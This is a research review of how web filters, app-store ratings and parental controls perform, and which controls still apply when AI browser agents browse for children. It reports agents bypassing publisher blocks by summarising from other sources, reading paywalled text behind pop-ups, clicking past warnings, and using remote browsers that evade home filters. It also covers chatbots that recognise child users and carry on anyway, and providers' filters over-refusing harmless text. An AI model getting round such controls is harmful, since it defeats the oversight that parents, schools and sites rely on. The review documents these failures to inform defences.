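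Lawyers on the other side used Stark's figures too. The Sun Journal quoted an attorney for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which was challenging the law, as saying that filters were "more than 90 percent effective". The 91% was accurate for the strictest filter, but that filter also blocked nearly a quarter of clean pages. These figures can't be used to judge today's products, because the web and the filters have changed greatly in 20 years, but the arithmetic still applies to any filter meant to catch something rare.

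### School filters and who pays for overblocking

The Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA) of 2000 requires American schools that take federal internet subsidies to keep pupils from seeing obscene images. The Markup asked 26 school districts what their filters had blocked, and 16 supplied records. Their filters logged more than 1.9 billion blocks in a month. Many were of adverts or images within a page, which pupils might not notice.

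The records cannot give an overblocking rate because they do not count the pages that pupils opened successfully. The Markup's *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (2024) adds that the records mix pupils with staff and guests. Two districts said they blocked the dictionary site merriam-webster.com and similar pages only for guests. The districts studied were also not typical, because The Markup began with the 15 that had banned the most books.

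The records are better evidence of what schools block. Games and social media were the most frequently blocked categories, and pornography did not reach the top ten in any of the 13 districts that supplied categories. Much of this blocking was deliberate, and a school that chooses to block games is not overblocking when it does so, even though the law does not require it. But the filter in Forsyth County, Georgia, also blocked a video of Picasso painting and an analysis of his *Guernica*, and those blocks are hard to explain under any sensible rule.

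In other cases, whether a block is wrong depends on the rule used to judge it. The Rockwood district in Missouri blocked a category called "human sexuality", which included The Trevor Project, a suicide-prevention service for young LGBTQ+ people. Its filter allowed the sites of groups opposed to LGBTQ+ rights. The district later unblocked The Trevor Project for high schools but not for younger pupils. The filter correctly applied the district's own rule, but it overblocked by the standard of a law about obscene images, and some of the affected pupils may have badly needed the site.

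The Markup's *Online Censorship In Schools Is ‘More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* (2025) reports on a more recent national survey by the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American digital rights group. About 70% of both teachers and students said that filters got in the way of assignments. One 15-year-old in California described a Spanish lesson for which the teacher had collected links from the broadcaster Telemundo, but the filter blocked all of them. The survey shows how many people run into the problem, but not how often. Three-quarters of teachers also said that students used workarounds.

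Students with a phone and a data plan can work around the filter more easily. One Rockwood student told The Markup that she found blocked PDFs on her phone, emailed them to herself and opened them on her school laptop. A student who has only the school's laptop and connection can't do this. In an earlier edition of the survey, 62% of teachers in high-poverty schools said filtering could make assignments harder, compared with 50% in schools with less poverty.

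Ten of the 16 districts gave students no way to appeal a block, and another three accepted requests only through a teacher. CIPA gives districts little reason to do better, because under it a school can lose its subsidy for failing to filter pornography but faces no penalty for filtering too much.

### Language models as filters

Language models should avoid some of these mistakes, since they can read a whole page and distinguish sex education from pornography. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) found almost no overblocking in 40,800 tests of six models on books that people had tried to restrict. The models declined to discuss the books in 0.07% of cases. They varied the strength of their warnings instead. A parent who wanted to keep a child away from one of those books would consider this underblocking.

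Companies that sell access to language models also filter inputs, some much more crudely. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (2026), models received large batches of introductions to Wikipedia articles. Two of the six providers, both hosted in China, refused some batches. Z.ai rejected every batch of 1,024 introductions as "potentially unsafe or sensitive content", and Moonshot rejected most as high risk. Smaller batches got through, presumably because they were less likely to contain a passage that set off the filter.

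Neither company's error message identified the passage at fault. To find the individual triggers for Moonshot's filter, the researchers had to split the batch repeatedly and make 105 requests. The filter also let one request through twice, then blocked an identical request ten times in a row. These filters may have been enforcing rules unrelated to children, but a parent or school would still struggle to correct a filter whose blocks are unexplained and inconsistent.

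A language model used as a filter can also refuse to judge content. *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models* (2026) used Google's Gemini to judge whether videos were harmful. Gemini's safety layer refused about 1.1% of all inputs. Among items found by searching for harmful themes, it refused about 4.8% of those in the nudity category and almost none of those about gambling. That part of the study had only 23 refusals, but the pattern makes sense because the material a filter most needs to judge is also material a model may refuse to process. Anyone building a filter this way has to decide whether to block content when the model refuses to judge it. For a child's account, the filter probably should, though it would also block a few harmless pages.

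Tests of chatbots for children have often measured only what the chatbots miss, not what they wrongly block. *MinorBench* (2025) put 299 unsuitable requests to six models, with four different sets of background instructions, and counted refusals. A chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect score. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of OpenAI's Parental Control System* (2026) is more informative because it measured how much harmful material got through, how often the system overblocked, and whether the system sent a notification. The researchers refined test questions in seven areas, including pornography, fraud and health advice, then entered them in a child's ChatGPT account with parental controls on. Both studies tested what a chatbot writes, which may differ from what the same model would open or buy as an agent.

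### App stores and the 13-year-old accounts

App age ratings work as a filter when a parent limits a child to apps rated for 13 and under. In October 2026, news outlets reported that accounts for 13-year-olds could reach 135 apps for making sexualised images of people. The figure comes from *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), an investigation by the Tech Transparency Project, which campaigns for more accountability from technology companies.

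The investigators created two Apple accounts and two Google accounts for a 13-year-old American boy. One account in each pair had parental controls, which limited it to apps rated for his age and required a parent to approve downloads and purchases. The investigators ran 14 searches, such as "face swap" and "AI photo editor", and downloaded the first 15 apps from each. They tested the apps on AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist. Both stores blocked four of the search terms, including "nudify", and Apple blocked a fifth.

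| Account | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Without parental controls | 61 apps | 47 apps |
| With parental controls | 24 apps | 51 apps |

These counts come from EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026). They add up to more than 135 because some apps appeared on several accounts. Apple's controls seem to have removed more than half of the apps. Google's controls made no useful difference, and the four extra apps could easily be chance, since there was one account of each kind. Google allowed ten of the searches, so the 51 apps came from at most 150 results.

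The investigators approved the downloads from a linked parent account whenever the rating allowed them, so the result applies to a parent who trusts the ratings. A warier parent might have refused. Paid features were less well protected. The investigators bought them with gift cards and no alert reached the parent account, which Apple said should not have happened.

The 135 apps include ones that could put a person in a bikini or lingerie, and the group did not specify how many could produce full nudity. Apple objected to the label for some ordinary editing apps. The apps' combined 5.5 billion downloads cover users of all ages, so they do not show how many teenagers have used the apps.

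The ratings fail partly because both stores rely on developers' descriptions of their apps. Apple also blames developers who add the forbidden feature after its review. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes a network of more than 400 apps and websites that look innocent and reveal a deepfake tool only after installation. A review before release would miss the tool. By late September, Apple had removed 25 of the apps that the Tech Transparency Project identified and Google had removed six, but the apps still worked on the test phones.

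*Nudification, murder- and gambling-themed apps flagged in IMDA’s first app store audit* (Koh, 2026) describes an audit by Singapore's media regulator that gives a very different impression. The regulator reviewed 7,000 apps across five stores between April and December 2025 and found 65 with objectionable content and 24 with an age rating that was too low, together 1.3% of the apps. The American investigators looked specifically for unsuitable apps, as a curious teenager might, while the regulator reviewed a much wider range. Neither result is an underblocking rate, which would require knowing how many unsuitable apps the stores had kept away from children.

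### Do household filters reduce what children see?

A filter can score well in a test and still make little difference to what a child sees, if the child gets round it or sees the same material on a friend's phone. *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (Przybylski and Nash, 2018) compared children whose parents used filters with children whose parents did not.

Przybylski and Nash's first study used 2010 data on 13,176 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 16, mostly from EU countries. About 16% of children in filtered homes had seen sexual images online in the past year, compared with 23% in unfiltered homes. If filters caused the whole difference, 15 households would have to use filters to protect one more child. For different kinds of image, the number ranged from 17 for nudity to 77 for violent pornography. Przybylski and Nash had decided that filters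 would be worthwhile if the number was below ten, a standard borrowed from medicine.

Age probably explains part of the difference. Parents used filters about twice as often for 11-year-olds as for 16-year-olds, and the younger children were much less likely to have seen sexual images anyway. A rough calculation from the paper's figures, assuming equal numbers of children at each age, suggests that age alone would produce about three of the seven percentage points.

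The second study surveyed 1,004 British 14- and 15-year-olds and their parents, and the researchers registered their analysis plan before collecting the data. Exposure over six months was 39% with or without a filter. Children in filtered homes were more likely to report having seen violent pornography, at 14% compared with 7%. Filters are unlikely to have caused this difference. Some parents may have turned on a filter because of something their child had already seen, which a one-time survey cannot rule out.

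Przybylski and Nash overstate the British result when they call it "conclusive evidence" that filters were ineffective. With samples of this size, the margin of error on the difference is about six percentage points either way, so the survey can rule out a filter that protects one child in every ten households but not one that protects one in every 17. The survey also relied on parents to report whether they had a filter and on teenagers to report what they had seen. The questions were broad enough to include health information and films rated 18. Przybylski and Nash want randomised trials, in which chance decides which families get a filter.

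### What the errors are worth

A filter that makes mistakes is still worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the access it takes away. In the example of 10,000 pages, the filter blocks 270 forbidden pages and 388 allowed ones, so it is worth having if seeing one forbidden page is at least 1.4 times as bad as losing one allowed page. Many parents of a seven-year-old would readily accept that ratio. AOL's strictest filter, on random pages, would be worth having only if seeing a forbidden page were more than 22 times as bad as losing an allowed one.

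The calculation is crude because the harm of wrongly blocking a page and the benefit of rightly blocking one both vary. Blocking a video of zoo animals does a child almost no harm, while blocking The Trevor Project could matter a great deal. Blocking a pornographic page prevents less harm if a determined 15-year-old finds another a minute later, and may prevent more if the child was not looking for it. *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of Technological Interventions to Prevent Adolescents’ Exposure*, an Australian study, notes that accidental viewing may be more harmful than deliberate viewing because of the shock. Filters are therefore easier to justify for young children who find pornography by accident than for teenagers who look for it.

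The right setting also depends on the person. Maya, the 14-year-old, has good reasons to read about contraception, and her parents could block gambling sites strictly while leaving health sites unblocked. Daniel, who has excluded himself from gambling, might accept a filter that also blocks football news pages with betting adverts, since one betting site that the filter misses could harm him far more than losing a match report.

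Strict filters are more tolerable when mistakes can be corrected quickly. The US Supreme Court upheld CIPA's filtering rules for libraries in 2003 partly because adults could ask for a site to be unblocked. But people can ask only if they know about the block. The students in the Spanish lesson saw a padlock on every Telemundo link, and their teacher changed the lesson. An agent that hit the same blocks might use other sources without telling the user, and over a long task many wrongful blocks could go unnoticed.

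## Which existing controls still work when an agent does the browsing?

An agent in a local browser should face many of the same controls as a person using that browser. An agent in a remote browser bypasses nearly all controls on the home network and the user's devices, but website logins and card limits still apply. Most of this is inference from how the controls work and from companies' documentation. No published study appears to have tested which sites a browser agent can reach behind a parental control or school filter.

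The closest tests did not examine agents browsing on behalf of restricted users. Common Sense Media's *Risk Assessments* imitate the questions that children and teenagers ask AI products, but they examine conversations. Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) tested eight agents as they browsed in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, but they looked for privacy and security problems.

| Control | What it observes | Agent in a local browser | Agent in a remote browser |
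|---|---|---|---|
| Router or DNS filter | Names of sites that devices on the wi-fi look up | Still observes them | Observes only a connection to the agent provider |
| Device control | Apps in use and time spent | Observes the browser as usual | Observes the chat at most, and nothing once the device is off |
| Browser settings and extensions | Pages opened in one profile of one browser | Works only if the agent uses that profile | Does not apply |
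| Website age gate | The visitor's apparent location, and an answer or proof of age | Appears as usual, but the agent may answer it | May not appear if the server is abroad |
| Login | Account details and saved sign-ins | Works, but existing sign-ins carry over | Works, usually with a fresh sign-in the first time |
| Payment card | The card, the shop and the amount | Works | Works |

### Controls at home

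A DNS filter on the router blocks a betting site whether Maya or her agent requests it. This should work for any agent in a local browser, provided the browser uses the router's DNS service. With a remote browser, the provider's servers look up the betting site, and the router handles only the connection to the provider. Parents could block the provider's address on the router, but then nobody on the wi-fi could use the agent.

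Device controls mostly limit apps and time. Google's Family Link lets a parent block apps, set daily screen time and lock a device remotely. Locking the device interrupts an agent that needs its browser, but an agent using a remote browser can continue. Blocking a betting company's app doesn't block its website, which a browser agent would use.

Browser settings and extensions may not apply to an agent, even one that runs locally. Ukani and colleagues found that Browser Use, an open-source agent, opens the user's own copy of Chrome with a separate profile, so it doesn't load the user's history or passwords. A filtering extension installed only in a child's profile would presumably not load either.

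They also sent each agent to a harmless test page that Google lists as a phishing site, to see whether the browser's usual warning appeared. Six of the eight agents showed no warning, and the other two showed one inherited from the underlying browser. Three of the six without a warning (Comet, Amazon's Nova Act and Browser Use) were running in local browsers, so running an agent on the person's own computer does not guarantee that the browser's protections will work. These tests date from 2025, so newer versions may behave differently.

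Organisations have better tools than parents. Google's administrator guide, *Gemini in Chrome*, lists policies that allow or block particular addresses for auto browse. It describes auto browse as not yet available to managed users, although Google Cloud has announced that eligible business customers can turn it on. Administrators can also apply their Chrome policies to Perplexity's Comet browser, according to a help article by the company's Emilio Morales.

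Remote browsers can have filters too. An Amazon post, republished by traeai, describes a remote browser for agents that accepts Chrome's business policies, including lists of blocked addresses. Whoever runs the agent sets those policies, so a company can set them for its staff, but a parent whose child uses a consumer agent can't, because the parent has no access to the provider's servers.

### Controls at the website and the bank

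A tick-box age gate would probably stop few agents. Nobody seems to have measured this, but Ukani and colleagues tested something similar with cookie banners. They built a shopping page that showed no products until the visitor accepted or rejected cookies, and asked each agent to find the cheapest shoes. Four of the eight agents accepted all cookies and two rejected them. Comet's built-in ad blocker removed the banner, and Google's Project Mariner asked the user what to do.

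The agents that accepted cookies gained nothing by it, because rejecting them would also have opened the page. At an age gate, only "yes, I am over 18" lets the visitor in, which gives an agent more reason to click it. The agent may not know the user's age, and if it is working in an adult's account, "yes" may look like the right answer. In another test, Browser Use clicked past a security warning to finish its task.

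Gates also differ in whether the site sends the page before the visitor has answered. *How AI Browsers Sneak Past Blockers and Paywalls* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes the same difference among news sites. The magazine's reporters asked Comet and Atlas, a browser that OpenAI had just released, for a 9,000-word article that *MIT Technology Review* reserves for subscribers. Both retrieved the full text because the site loads the whole article and covers it with a pop-up, which hides the words from a person but not from software that reads the page's code. *The Wall Street Journal* and Bloomberg don't send the full text until a subscriber has signed in. An age gate would avoid this weakness if it withheld the page in the same way, but not if it were only a pop-up.

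A check that needs a face or an identity document is harder for an agent to complete alone. The agent would probably hand the task to whoever is at the screen, and the check would then work about as well as it does in ordinary browsing. However, an agent using a local browser signed in to an adult's account may never encounter the check if the service has saved an earlier result.

Remote browsers can also interfere with age checks that depend on a visitor's country. In the Milan tests of adult sites, visitors from the UK met far more age checks than visitors from Italy. Sites infer a visitor's location from the internet address that contacts them, and a remote browser uses its provider's address. *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026) studied AI search tools, which fetch pages without clicking through them, and found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's requests came from one or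 two cloud networks. If a remote browser's server is in a country where sites show fewer checks, a child in Britain could avoid a British age check without intending to, whereas a child who uses a VPN has to choose to do so.

Login-based controls work better because the website checks the account rather than the browser, so Daniel's self-exclusion should still work wherever the browser is running. Borrowed accounts are again the weak point. If Maya's father is signed in to a betting site on the family laptop, the site can't detect that the agent is working for Maya.

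Card limits are probably the most robust of these controls. The bank receives the same payment request whether a person or an agent is browsing, and a weekly limit on Maya's own card would cover every shop, unlike a limit inside one shop's app. Family Link's purchase approval is much narrower, covering only purchases through Google Play's billing system. Neither control helps if the agent pays with her father's saved card. A card limit also doesn't restrict what Maya buys.

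### Maya's controls and Google's agents

Google's documentation is detailed enough to work through an example. According to Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps*, Spark is not available in the UK, so suppose that Maya's family lives in a country where it is. Google requires users of Gemini in Chrome to be 18 or over, so suppose that she uses her father's Chrome profile on the family laptop. Her parents have blocked gambling sites on the router and in her own Chrome profile, and the router disconnects the laptop at 21:00. Google describes how Spark moves between browsers, but what each of the parents' controls would detect is inferred.

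At 20:45, Maya asks Spark to find the best odds on Saturday's match. Spark starts in the local browser, which can reach the same sites as the laptop. The router blocks lookups of the betting sites, so Spark either reports that it cannot open them or looks for the odds elsewhere, perhaps on a sports news site that the router allows.

The filter in Maya's own profile has no effect here, because Google applies Family Link's settings only where the child is signed in. If Google's rules work as written, that filter and auto browse should never operate in the same profile, since the filter is for supervised children and auto browse is for adults.

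When the router disconnects the laptop at 21:00, Spark may move to a remote browser. Google's servers would then open the betting sites, so the curfew would have caused the task to bypass the gambling filter. Maya could then read the odds on a phone using mobile data.

Her father might cause the same thing by trying to stop the task. According to Google, after someone clicks Stop in Chrome's side panel, Gemini may abandon the task or continue it with a remote browser or another tool. To cancel the task completely, he has to click Stop in Spark's text box. He can also turn off Spark's use of the browser on that laptop, but the help page doesn't say whether this also prevents Spark from using a remote browser.

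He would have some record of what happened. Chrome's history lists the sites Gemini visited in the local browser and marks them with an icon. Google stores the remote browser's data separately, so remote visits probably do not appear in that list. The task thread in his Gemini account shows the steps Spark has completed, and he could check it if he knew that Maya had been using his account.

Maya would find it harder to place a bet than to read the odds. When a website asks for a sign-in, Spark's remote browser stops until the user takes over. It then saves the cookies for future sessions, so a later task on the same site may not stop for a sign-in. In the local browser, Spark can use accounts that are already signed in. Google's *Gemini Spark now integrates with Chrome* describes handing payments back to the user, but here the user is Maya, who could complete the payment herself.

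Scheduled tasks complicate the curfew further, because Maya could ask at 18:00 for something to happen at 23:00. Google warns that a schedule may run while the user is offline, but states on the same help page that schedules will not run if the device is off, so parents can't rely on switching off the laptop to enforce a bedtime.

### Forbidden content in a summary

Most web filters act when a browser requests a page, so they miss a page that an agent has read elsewhere and summarised in the chat. The router detects only a connection to Gemini or ChatGPT, whatever the answer is about. If Maya's parents wanted to keep her off gambling sites because of the sign-up offers and games, a plain list of odds may do little harm. But a detailed description of a violent video could harm a child who never visits the site that hosts it.

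When a child asks about a forbidden site, an AI service sometimes answers from a stored copy without contacting the site. Chen, Canini and colleagues put unique codes on web pages they controlled, then asked AI services about the pages from one account and again from another. The second question asked for a code that the first answer had not contained. If the service gave the right code and the researchers' server had received no new request, the service must have kept a copy of the page.

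The ChatGPT and Claude apps reused a saved copy of a page across two people's accounts in all three trials. Grok did so in two of three, and Gemini's app fetched the page again each time. In tests through the companies' programming interfaces, OpenAI fetched pages again after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic and xAI gave outdated answers for a day or more. The researchers used harmless test pages and did not study children. But a service that reuses copies could presumably answer a child's question from a page it had fetched for an adult. The request would never reach the website's age gate, so only the provider could apply the restriction.

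An agent can also get round a block on one source by using others. CJR's reporters asked Atlas to summarise an article from PCMag, whose parent company was suing OpenAI. Atlas avoided the article and pieced together a summary from tweets about it, syndicated copies, citations in other outlets and related coverage. When they asked about an article from *The New York Times*, which was also suing OpenAI, Atlas summarised reporting from four other news organisations. The reporters did not see Comet avoid publishers in this way.

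These tests examined how publishers block AI companies from their articles, not how parents block harmful material from their children. The reporters were adults and described only a few examples, so the tests don't show how often agents work around blocks. They do show that an agent may look for a way around a block instead of stopping. If a parent blocks one gossip site, an agent might defeat the purpose by summarising the same story from three others, though the same behaviour would help a pupil whose school filter wrongly blocks a news site.

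A filter that reads the text on the child's screen could catch some of these summaries, because it doesn't depend on where the text came from. Gaggle (2026), which sells such a filter to American schools, says its product analyses each page as it loads and blocks pupils' attempts to reach restricted material through AI search answers. This is a marketing claim, and Gaggle gives no error rate. It also covers only AI search, not agents that act. The approach is plausible, but the filter would make both kinds of error described in the last section, and it works only on devices where it is installed.

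### When sites refuse every agent

Websites could avoid some of these problems by blocking all agents, but they would also block many uses that no rule forbids. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026), in *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, measured how often sites already block agents. They requested pages from 4,705 popular sites as an ordinary Chrome browser and as various AI tools, changing only the name given in the request.

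| Name given with the request | Share of sites that refused it |
|---|---|
| Firefox | 0.5% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% |
| Claude's page fetcher | 17.7% |
| ChatGPT's page fetcher | 21.2% |

On a home connection, the refusal rates for the Claude and ChatGPT names were lower, at 13.4% and 16.0%. Less popular sites also refused them less often. In 88% of the refusals of fetchers like these, the site's robots.txt file, which lists what automated visitors may read, did not exclude the fetcher.

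These figures overstate how often sites block the companies' own tools, because the researchers sent their own requests under those tools' names. They also had Anthropic's real fetcher, which uses IP addresses that Anthropic publishes, request 180 of the pages that had blocked their imitation of it. The real fetcher retrieved 77% of them and declined to fetch 14%, while sites blocked only 2%. Many sites therefore seem to be refusing visitors that cannot prove who they are. Checking addresses does not help people who use agents from small developers without published addresses.

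Shops, travel companies, banks and government sites tended to refuse all automated visitors, though people have good reasons to send agents to them. *Build the web for agents, not agents for the web (2025)* argues that general exclusion rules penalise agents used as assistive technology along with those that copy pages in bulk. Someone who cannot easily use a mouse may need an agent to fill in a benefits form, and a site that refuses all agents shuts that person out without protecting any child.

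The user may not realise that a site has refused the agent. Chen, Chen and Karray had six language models answer questions about 38 pages that had refused an imitation agent, using only what that agent had received. Their answers almost always differed from answers based on the real page in ways that would matter to a user. A refusal can also continue after its cause has been fixed. In tests by Chen, Canini and colleagues, Anthropic's tool did not retry a page that had refused it, even about 11 hours after the researchers had fixed the page.

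Hiding what an agent is can also help it avoid being blocked. When the researchers' software claimed to be Chrome instead of an AI tool, 61% of the refusals disappeared. Atlas already looked like an ordinary Chrome browser to websites, according to CJR, so a site could not easily block it without blocking people too. A betting site that wanted stricter checks for agents would first have to recognise them, and those that identify themselves as agents are the easiest to refuse.

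Some schools have banned AI browsers. In October 2025, Plymouth-Canton Community Schools, a district in Michigan, told teachers and students not to use browsers such as Atlas and Comet for school business, mainly because of the risk to students' data. The rule is simple to explain, but it also bars a teacher from having an AI browser compare museum opening times for a class trip.

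## How do agent providers recognise and limit restricted users?

An agent provider can apply a restriction wherever the agent's browser is running, because it controls the agent and holds the user's account. It must first decide that an account belongs to a restricted user, then limit what the agent may do. Either step can fail on its own. The evidence here comes from companies' published rules and from tests in which researchers posed as children. The tests mostly covered conversations with chatbots, and none appears to have involved a browser agent carrying out a task for a child.

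### Deciding whose account it is

The easiest method is to ask users their age, as ChatGPT does when they sign up. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says that anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 is automatically placed in ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections and settings launched on 18 August 2026. A child who claims to be an adult avoids these protections, and the British surveys of age checks found that giving a false birth date was the most common way to get around them.

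OpenAI predicts users' ages from their behaviour. Its *Our approach to age prediction*, from January 2026, lists signals including the age of the account, the times of day when the user is active, patterns of use and the user's stated age. *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also from OpenAI, adds the general topics a user discusses. If the prediction suggests that a supposed adult is under 18, OpenAI moves the account to ChatGPT for Teens and emails the user about verifying their age. Google has tested a similar model in the US that uses search history and YouTube viewing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers*.

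Age predictions can be wrong in both directions. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode who saw verification as an invasion of privacy. Mistaking minors for adults matters more for enforcing restrictions. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing a *Wall Street Journal* report from March 2026, says the system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so about 12 million teenagers could be misclassified. The real number may be much lower, because many teenagers presumably give their true age, and OpenAI may have improved the system since.

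For its October 2026 assessment *ChatGPT for Teens*, Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for families, tried to trigger ChatGPT's age prediction. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and then wrote like young teenagers. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 different prompts in more than 160 chats, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They also said outright that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but none of the accounts moved into the teen version.

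That result is compatible with an error rate of 12%, since a handful of accounts is too few to estimate one. The prediction also relies partly on how people use an account over time, so a week may have been too short for an accurate prediction. Even so, a week is a long time for a 13-year-old to have an agent with adult permissions.

A document or face check gives OpenAI better evidence of age, but only for the person who completed it. Persona, an outside company, asks for a live selfie, a government ID or both, depending on the country, and deletes them within seven days. Once someone has verified their age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on the account. This is reasonable for an adult whom the system mistook for a minor. But if Maya, who is 14, uses her father's verified account, it will not switch to teen mode, even if she often talks about school.

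Mistakes are also easier to correct when an adult is put in teen mode, because the adult has a reason to verify their age. A teenager in adult mode has a reason to keep quiet, and OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says that parents cannot verify a teenager's age for them. If ChatGPT wrongly classifies Maya as 18, it notifies her parents and removes their controls, but only Maya can prove her real age.

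Providers can let a parent, who knows the child's age, link their account to the child's. OpenAI has offered this since September 2025. Either the parent or the teenager can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*, as of November 2026, says that either can also end the link at any time. If the teenager ends it, the parent is notified and can no longer manage the settings. The parent's rules therefore last only as long as the teenager accepts them, though the teenager's account should still be a teen account.

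Parents who are used to router filters may expect more from a linked account than it provides, because a child can unlink the account but has no button to switch off the filter. Notifying the parent when a child unlinks is better than nothing, and many teenagers would rather keep the link than argue about it at home. A 17-year-old might also have good reasons to leave a controlling parent's supervision.

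### Chatbots that recognise a child and carry on

A conversation sometimes provides better evidence of a user's age than the account does. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats*, Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues (2026) tested whether five chatbots (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity) recognised children under 13 and acted on this. The companies' policies excluded these children, except that Google allowed them to use Gemini through parent-supervised accounts.

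The researchers ran 1,050 experiments in December 2025 and January 2026. A script opened each chatbot in a private window without logging in, then typed a message in the style of a child aged five, seven, nine or 11, spelling mistakes included. It asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. Finally, it asked for a short poem about dogs, to check whether the chatbot was still answering.

| What the chatbot had to go on | Guesses that were under 13 |
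|---|---|
| One explicit statement, such as an age or school year | 93% |
| One hint, such as a question about a children's game | 19% |
| Six hints in the same chat | 42% |

Hints were least useful near the age limit. After six hints, the chatbots correctly judged the five-year-old to be under 13 in ten of 15 chats, but the 11-year-old in only one of 15. They did better with teenagers, whose prompts mentioned topics such as exams and school sports, and placed them between 13 and 17 in 78% to 87% of guesses. Those prompts were written to suggest a teenager, however. Real requests to an agent may contain fewer clues, and some, such as "Find the best odds on Saturday's match", contain almost none.

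No chatbot blocked a child, even after the user explicitly stated their age. Figueira and colleagues call this wilful ignorance, because some chatbots denied that the user was a child while replying in childish language. At least one of their examples looks more like confusion. ChatGPT calculated that a user born in July 2020 was five, then said it had been joking and that the user was 16 because the year was 2026.

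Since nobody was logged in, the companies had no account to move into a children's version, but they could still have ended the chat or asked for a parent. Common Sense Media found the same gap on logged-in accounts, where ChatGPT talked to a 13-year-old as a 13-year-old but kept the adult settings. An agent could also have this problem if the model planning a task correctly identifies Maya as 14 but the browser's permissions come from an account with a listed age of 19.

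### What the companies allow

The companies disagree about whether a teenager should have an agent at all.

| Company | Minimum age | Agent for under-18s | What a parent can change | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | Yes, on by default | Can turn the remote browser off | November 2026 |
| Google | Under 13 only with a parent's supervision | No auto browse | Can turn off Gemini in Chrome | August 2026 |
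| Anthropic | 18 | No | Not applicable | Undated terms |
| Perplexity | 13, with parental consent | Unclear | Unclear | Mid-2026 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 13 | Unclear | Unclear | January 2026 |

OpenAI gives parents two switches for ChatGPT Work, its current agent. "Cloud browser" controls whether the agent can visit public websites in its remote browser. "Codex network access" controls whether code the agent runs can connect to online services. Both are on by default, and turning off one does not affect the other. Neither turns off ChatGPT's search, so a teenager whose parents have turned off both can still get answers drawn from the web. OpenAI lists no parental switch for the browser built into ChatGPT's desktop app.

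These parental controls have changed as the products have. Tom's Guide's *You can control what your kids see in ChatGPT*, written before age prediction arrived, describes a switch that disabled agent mode in OpenAI's Atlas browser, but OpenAI's November list doesn't include it. A guide from Internet Matters also includes controls for Atlas. A parent who set up the controls in 2025 would have to check the settings again to find the new ones.

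The controls cover only some of Maya's family rules. "Quiet hours" blocks all of ChatGPT, including ChatGPT Work, so her parents could set it to start at 21:00. They can block gambling and alcohol sites in the remote browser only by turning off the whole browser, and there is no setting for her £30 weekly limit. OpenAI also warns that some changes apply only to new conversations, so turning off the browser might not stop a task already under way.

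Her parents would also learn little about what the agent had done. OpenAI doesn't let parents read conversations or follow activity, which protects a teenager's privacy. It sends alerts about a few serious dangers, such as self-harm, but not about gambling, purchases or the sites an agent has opened. Some alerts don't cover the agent, such as those about disordered eating, which apply to chats but not to ChatGPT Work.

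ChatGPT's cloud browser runs remotely, so it bypasses a home's router filter. Engadget's *How to set up ChatGPT's parental controls to protect your teen* suggests that parents can probably ignore the two agent switches for now, since few teenagers are likely to use ChatGPT Work. That may be true of most families, but it is poor advice for one that relies on a router filter. Turning off the cloud browser takes a few seconds and makes no difference to a teenager who never uses it.

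According to Google's *Use Gemini in Chrome*, as of August 2026, users under 18 cannot use auto browse, the agent feature, but teenagers with access to Gemini in Chrome can use the assistant for tasks such as summarising a page. Parents who supervise a child aged 13 or over can turn off Gemini in Chrome through Family Link.

Parents and schools have less control over Google's search engine. Testers for Common Sense Media's *Google's AI Search Poses Unacceptable Risk to Kids* (2026) ran more than 2,600 searches from accounts for children aged 11 and 15, and found that neither parents nor schools could turn off the AI answers. The test did not involve an agent, but the finding means that a teenager whom Google bars from auto browse can still get a summary of pages she hasn't opened.

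Anthropic has the simplest rule, since its consumer terms require every user to be at least 18, whether they use chat or agents. When Common Sense Media assessed Anthropic's assistant, Claude, the company relied on users to report their own age. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* describes the stricter checks that followed. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would flag suspected minors, and in April 2026 it began using Persona, an identity-verification service. A privacy policy in force since 8 July lets the company demand proof of age or identity "in certain circumstances".

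In some US states, Anthropic also uses ages supplied by app stores, according to its *Minimum age requirement access restriction*. That check applies to the Claude mobile app, so a child who signs up through a website on a computer would presumably not face it.

Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, allows users aged 13 and over with parental consent. Common Sense Media tested the service between May and August 2026 and reports that the mobile app asks for an age, but people can use the website without an account. Perplexity can't easily establish parental consent when it doesn't know who is using the site. Microsoft's Copilot had a minimum age of 13 when Figueira and colleagues tested it. Microsoft does not appear to publish a separate age limit for agents.

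None of these arrangements would help Daniel, an adult who has excluded himself from gambling. The companies look for minors, and his account correctly identifies him as an adult. OpenAI's "Trusted Contact" feature lets adults name someone OpenAI can notify about a serious suicide risk, but it doesn't limit what an agent does. Even if Daniel could link his account to a friend's, as teenagers can with a parent's, he could end the link whenever he wanted to bet. Gamstop works because he can't end his exclusion at will.

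### Site lists for organisations, switches for families

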